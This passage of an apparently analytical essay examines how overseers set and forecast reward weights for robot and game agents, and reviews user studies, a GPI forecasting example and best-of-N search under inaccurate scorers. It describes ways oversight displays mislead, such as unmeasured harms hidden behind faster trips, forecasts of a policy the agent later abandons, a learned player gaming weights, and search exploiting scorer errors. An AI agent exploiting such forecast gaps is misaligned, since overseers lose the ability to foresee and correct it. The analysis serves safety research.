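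Designers choose the features before anyone gives a command, so they must guess what overseers will care about. The robot in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) had a weight for distance from people. At the highest setting it kept away from people, but it occasionally stayed close to obstacles before turning towards its goal. Sethuraman and colleagues gave their robot separate weights for distance from people and distance from objects. In a supermarket, it stayed an average of 1.06 metres from glass bottles when told to avoid them, compared with 0.94 metres otherwise. It still had no weight for noise or for blocking a doorway.

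A harm that no feature measures is worse than one with a low weight. If blocking a fire door saves the robot a second and affects no other feature, the robot will block the door whenever speed has a positive weight, and the overseer's display will show only a faster trip.

The best defence of the first premise is that designers can add features as they discover what they left out. With successor features, the agent can learn how often its existing policies block a door without learning a new policy, provided the recorded data include the state of each door. The overseer can then see a forecast of blocked doors and set a weight on them. But if every stored policy blocks the door, the agent may need a new base policy to avoid doing so. A preference-conditioned policy also needs retraining to accept the extra weight.

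Somebody also has to notice the harm first. A general penalty for departing from a harmless default, like the one Overman and Bayati used, can apply to some harms that nobody listed, if those harms change at least one of the scores used to calculate the penalty.

### Predicting the effect of a weight

People generally find weights easy to set. In *MyoInteract* (2026), twelve people, eight of them new to reinforcement learning, used sliders to define tasks for a simulated human body. They found the sliders intuitive, and most were satisfied with the trained behaviour.

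Choosing the right values is harder. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land between two flags. The participants watched 15 pairs of recorded landings and saw which landing in each pair an expert preferred. They could then adjust the weights and check whether the preferred landings earned more reward. Agents trained on the final weights of five participants landed on the pad only 20% of the time. If the reported spread reflects differences between participants, one participant's weights produced agents that almost always landed on the pad, and the other four participants' weights produced agents that almost never did.

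The other six participants also saw an alignment score. If there are no ties, this is the number of pairs the weights rank as the expert did, minus the number they rank the other way, divided by the total number of pairs. With 12 of the 15 pairs in the expert's order, the score is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. Agents trained on these participants' weights landed on the pad 63% of the time. The groups were very small, but Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, had already found that the score helps practitioners choose between ready-made reward functions. Even with the score, participants in the Lunar Lander study adjusted the weights 44 times on average. The researchers also assumed that the eight features were sufficient, so the first premise held by design.

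The second premise can be defended on the grounds that the Lunar Lander participants never saw an agent act on their weights, whereas someone with a run-time slider can move it, watch what happens and correct it. The exact values may also not matter much. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that in a simulated reaction task with no penalty for effort, agents reached 100% accuracy with any bonus weight between 0.5 and 100. But too large a weight on effort made agents fail the task. A run-time slider that behaves like this may do almost nothing over most of its range and then cause a failure.

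Watching an agent may not reveal much about the weights it is following. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained one agent to look for objects in simulated homes under five adjustable weights. They showed people pairs of routes, each produced for a different scenario, such as an urgent search or quiet operation, and asked which route better suited a given scenario. People chose the intended route 55% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system had inferred the weights from demonstrations, comparisons or written instructions. Even the method whose weights were closest to those of human experts reached only 65%, so much of the difficulty probably came from the agent's behaviour or from what people could see of it.

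The name of a weight can also mislead. When Sethuraman and colleagues asked for efficiency in the kitchen, the robot's route shortened from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip takes about 33 seconds instead of 14. "Efficiency" in this system means a short path, though the program that set the weights may also have changed the speed weight.

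Prioritizing safety had a similar side effect in the object search. When Hwang and colleagues gave safety four times the weight of each other aim, the average search fell from 86 steps to 52, and the agent explored much less of the house. It found the object in 50% of episodes, compared with 60% under equal weights, though that difference could be chance because each setting had only 100 episodes. Someone who asked for a safer search might have expected the agent to search more carefully rather than for fewer steps.

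### Forecasts for each feature

An overseer could foresee more if shown the expected total for each feature. Researchers have tested bar charts for this, with a separate bar for each kind of reward.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed people scenes from a driving game or from Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent. In both the driving game (127 participants analyzed) and Pac-Man (159), people who saw the bars judged the agent's priorities more accurately.

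They still found it hard to tell close priorities apart. One driving agent earned a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The success rate for this agent was 18% to 26% without the bars and 44% to 55% with them, depending on how the researchers chose the scenes. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. The bars improved accuracy more than confidence, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand the agent.

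The Pac-Man agents also show that an agent's weights can be a poor guide to its priorities. One agent had equal weights on three rewards, which were 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. It concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues determined what their agents preferred by examining the agents' predictions and moves over several full games.

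An operator who sets the weights mostly needs to know what the agent will do next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people with no background in AI could predict this. Participants watched an agent in a simple strategy game decide 14 times which of four areas to attack. Some saw bars for six kinds of reward, some saw maps of what most affected the agent's predictions, some saw both, and some saw neither.

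Afterwards, people who had seen the bars gave better descriptions of how the agent worked but were not reliably better at predicting its moves. At one decision, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong. At three others, people who had seen both kinds of explanation did worst, apparently because they had too much to consider. Participants made each prediction before they saw the bars for that decision. An overseer would normally see that forecast first, and the study did not test this important case.

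In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations trusted the system more and reported a lower mental workload. That trust is useful only if the forecasts are accurate.

### Forecasts that describe a different policy

A forecast can match the agent's stored values exactly and still be wrong about its behaviour. In Anderson and colleagues' game, the bars showed large expected penalties for hitting friendly units, even when the agent was attacking an enemy. During training, the agent had sometimes chosen its target at random, and its values included the resulting penalties even though the finished agent no longer chose at random.

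Suppose one target in four is friendly, the training policy chooses at random 10% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.9. The discounted number of later decisions is 9, so the forecast includes 9 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.225 hits on friendly units from random choices alone. The finished agent makes no random choices, so none of these hits occur. Only eight participants in the study noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

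With GPI, a forecast can instead miss harm the agent is about to cause, because it assumes the agent will stay with one base policy, but GPI can switch policies at any step.

Suppose a robot has three features: parcels delivered (the task), parcels broken (the harm) and noise. The command is (1, −1, 0). The robot passes three doors to a yard, one after another, and then reaches a storeroom. It can't turn back. If it enters the yard, it delivers 9 parcels and breaks 5. In the storeroom, it delivers 5 and breaks none if it carries them one at a time, or delivers 8 and breaks 2 if it stacks them.

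The robot has learned two base policies. The cautious policy always goes on to the storeroom and carries parcels one at a time. The hasty policy learned only to deliver as many parcels as possible, so it enters the yard at any door, but stacks the parcels if it is already in the storeroom. Entering the yard is worth 4 under the command. The table gives the forecasts for going on to the storeroom.

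| Place | If the cautious policy takes over afterwards | If the hasty policy takes over afterwards | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First door | (5, 0, 0), worth 5 | (9, 5, 0), worth 4 | 5 |
| Second door | (5, 0, 0), worth 5 | (9, 5, 0), worth 4 | 5 |
| Third door | (5, 0, 0), worth 5 | (8, 2, 0), worth 6 | 6 |

At the first door, the cautious policy has the best forecast, (5, 0, 0). The overseer sees five deliveries and no breakages and approves the command. Two steps later, at the third door, the next place is the storeroom, where the hasty policy would stack the parcels. GPI switches to the hasty policy, and the robot ends up with (8, 2, 0). The weighted total has risen from 5 to 6, as the GPI theorem allows, but two parcels are broken. The total would still be 6 if stacking also made a lot of noise.

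Under the weights (1, −1, 0), each extra delivery offsets one breakage, so an overseer who meant the weights literally can fairly be said to have agreed to this. But an overseer who was unsure about the weights, and approved them because the forecast showed no breakages, relied on a prediction about a policy that the robot then stopped following.

### Forecasting the composed policy

The overseer can fix this by forecasting the composed policy itself. Alegre and colleagues give that policy its own action value, separate from those of the base policies. In the example, working backwards from the storeroom gives a forecast of (8, 2, 0) at all three doors, so the overseer would see the two breakages before the robot moved.

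Each new command may require new experience or a model of the environment, as with a second round of GPI. If it does, following the command is no longer zero-shot.

With a good simulator, the overseer can run the command many times and average the feature totals. These runs include every switch between base policies. Rare harms remain a problem, because an accident that happens on one trip in a hundred will be absent from about 37% of batches of 100 runs.

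*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) shows how to evaluate policies that switch between base policies, using a predictive model of each base policy and no further learning. These policies switch with a fixed probability at each step, while GPI switches when another policy's forecast becomes more valuable. Suppose the robot starts with the cautious policy and has a 50% chance of changing permanently to the hasty one at each new place. It would then break 4 parcels on average, because it would usually go into the yard. An overseer who relied on this forecast would expect breakages but have the wrong number.

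Preference-conditioned policies are easier to forecast because their critic can predict each feature's total for the policy that will actually run, under the weights it will receive. As in the strategy game, the prediction may still reflect random choices made during training. It also assumes that nobody changes the weights later.

Alternatively, the agent can follow the policy whose forecast the overseer approved. In the example, the robot would stay with the cautious policy and give up one unit of reward. A hard limit on breakages would also rule out stacking.

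### When a program sets the weights

Sethuraman and colleagues argue that people find numerical weights hard to specify and interpret, so their system accepts instructions in words. One AI model describes the robot's camera images. A language model turns the user's remarks into rules, such as staying farther from people in a certain room. Another language model converts the rules that apply into four weights.

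The rules are in plain language, and the user can inspect and change them. The best defence of letting a program set the weights is that the person still decides the priorities through these rules, and the program only translates them into numbers.

The translation can go wrong. The researchers set weights by hand for 27 scenes and compared them with those from four language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error ranged from 0.10 for the best model to 0.44 for the worst. In another test, the image model they chose identified the type of room in 98.6% of pictures but found only 53.6% of the objects. They warn that the weights may change unexpectedly if a model detects a person who is not there or misses one who is.

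Twenty-four people also rated the rules and explanations, and the ratings were high. But the robot did not act on the resulting weights during that study, so participants were judging the wording and not the robot's behaviour.

Delay is another weakness. Describing the scene and producing new weights takes about 13 seconds, nearly as long as the robot's normal trip across the kitchen. The trained policy keeps running and avoiding collisions in the meantime, but if someone walks into the room, the robot may not give them extra space until its trip is almost over.

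A learned player is further from the fourth premise because it chooses weights to increase its own reward. It may send weights that mean "avoid both goods" to collect both, as at the two junctions. To oversee such a system, a person needs to examine both the player's reward and forecasts for the player and keyboard together. Banning negative weights would make the commands easier to read, but at the two junctions it would reduce the value to the user from 7 to 5.

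### Commands found by search

Sometimes a program tries many possible commands or actions and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose 2% of the candidates are harmful but have excellent predicted scores. The chance of including at least one harmful candidate is about 10% in a search through 5 candidates and 78% in a search through 75. A larger search can therefore produce a higher predicted score but a worse result.

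A person can cause the same problem by trying fifty slider settings and keeping the one with the best forecast. A second predictor that wasn't used in the search gives a fairer test of the chosen setting, provided that it doesn't share the first one's errors.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) studies such a search in simulated robot arms. A trained model proposes N short sequences of movements. A scorer predicts what each sequence would do over the next five control steps, then adds its safety and task scores, each weighted 0.5. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest total, and the process repeats. Like GPI, this method picks the highest weighted sum of predictions, but it does not combine base policies.

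The researchers deliberately made the scorer inaccurate, for example by having it simulate an arm that responded too strongly to commands. On the hardest human-safety tasks, raising N from 30 to 75 with this scorer cut safe completion from 77% to 64% and raised the share of runs with a safety violation from 13% to 20%. With an accurate scorer, safe completion stayed above 80%.

Khattar and colleagues singled out this group of tasks after seeing the results. The average predicted score also fell on these tasks, but a rising score hid worse behaviour on the easiest obstacle tasks when the scorer's predicted object positions were noisy. There, as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202 while the true score fell slightly and safe completion dropped from 32% to 20% (from 16 to 10 of 50 runs).

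Search with inaccurate scorers still helped a little overall. Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate scorer. But inaccurate scoring removed most of the safety benefit. Violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, while an accurate scorer reduced them to 4.5%.

Khattar and colleagues distinguish accepted unsafe choices from missed ones. In an accepted unsafe choice, the scorer predicts the violation but the task score outweighs it. Suppose one candidate action scores −0.2 for safety and 0.5 for the task, and another scores 0 and 0.2. With equal weights the totals are 0.15 and 0.10, so the robot takes the unsafe action even if every prediction is correct. Weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on the task would reverse the choice.

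A missed unsafe choice is an action that the scorer predicts will cause no violation but that does cause one. Raising the weight on safety does not prevent these choices, because the actions already have perfect safety scores. The researchers reanalysed saved decisions made with noisy object positions, considering only candidates that the scorer predicted to be safe. The number of missed unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

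The team tried two remedies with 75 candidates. One was to choose among them at random, favouring those with higher scores, so that a single overestimated score matters less. This raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the scorer simulated an arm that responded too weakly. With noisy positions, the gain was about one percentage point.

The other remedy was to have a program refit the safety and task weights to improve the true score. This helped on the hardest human-safety tasks but worsened results across the tasks with the weakly responding arm. With noisy positions, the program set the safety weight to zero, probably because the noisy safety predictions were of little use for ranking candidates. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. An overseer who saw only the zero weight might conclude that someone had decided to ignore safety.
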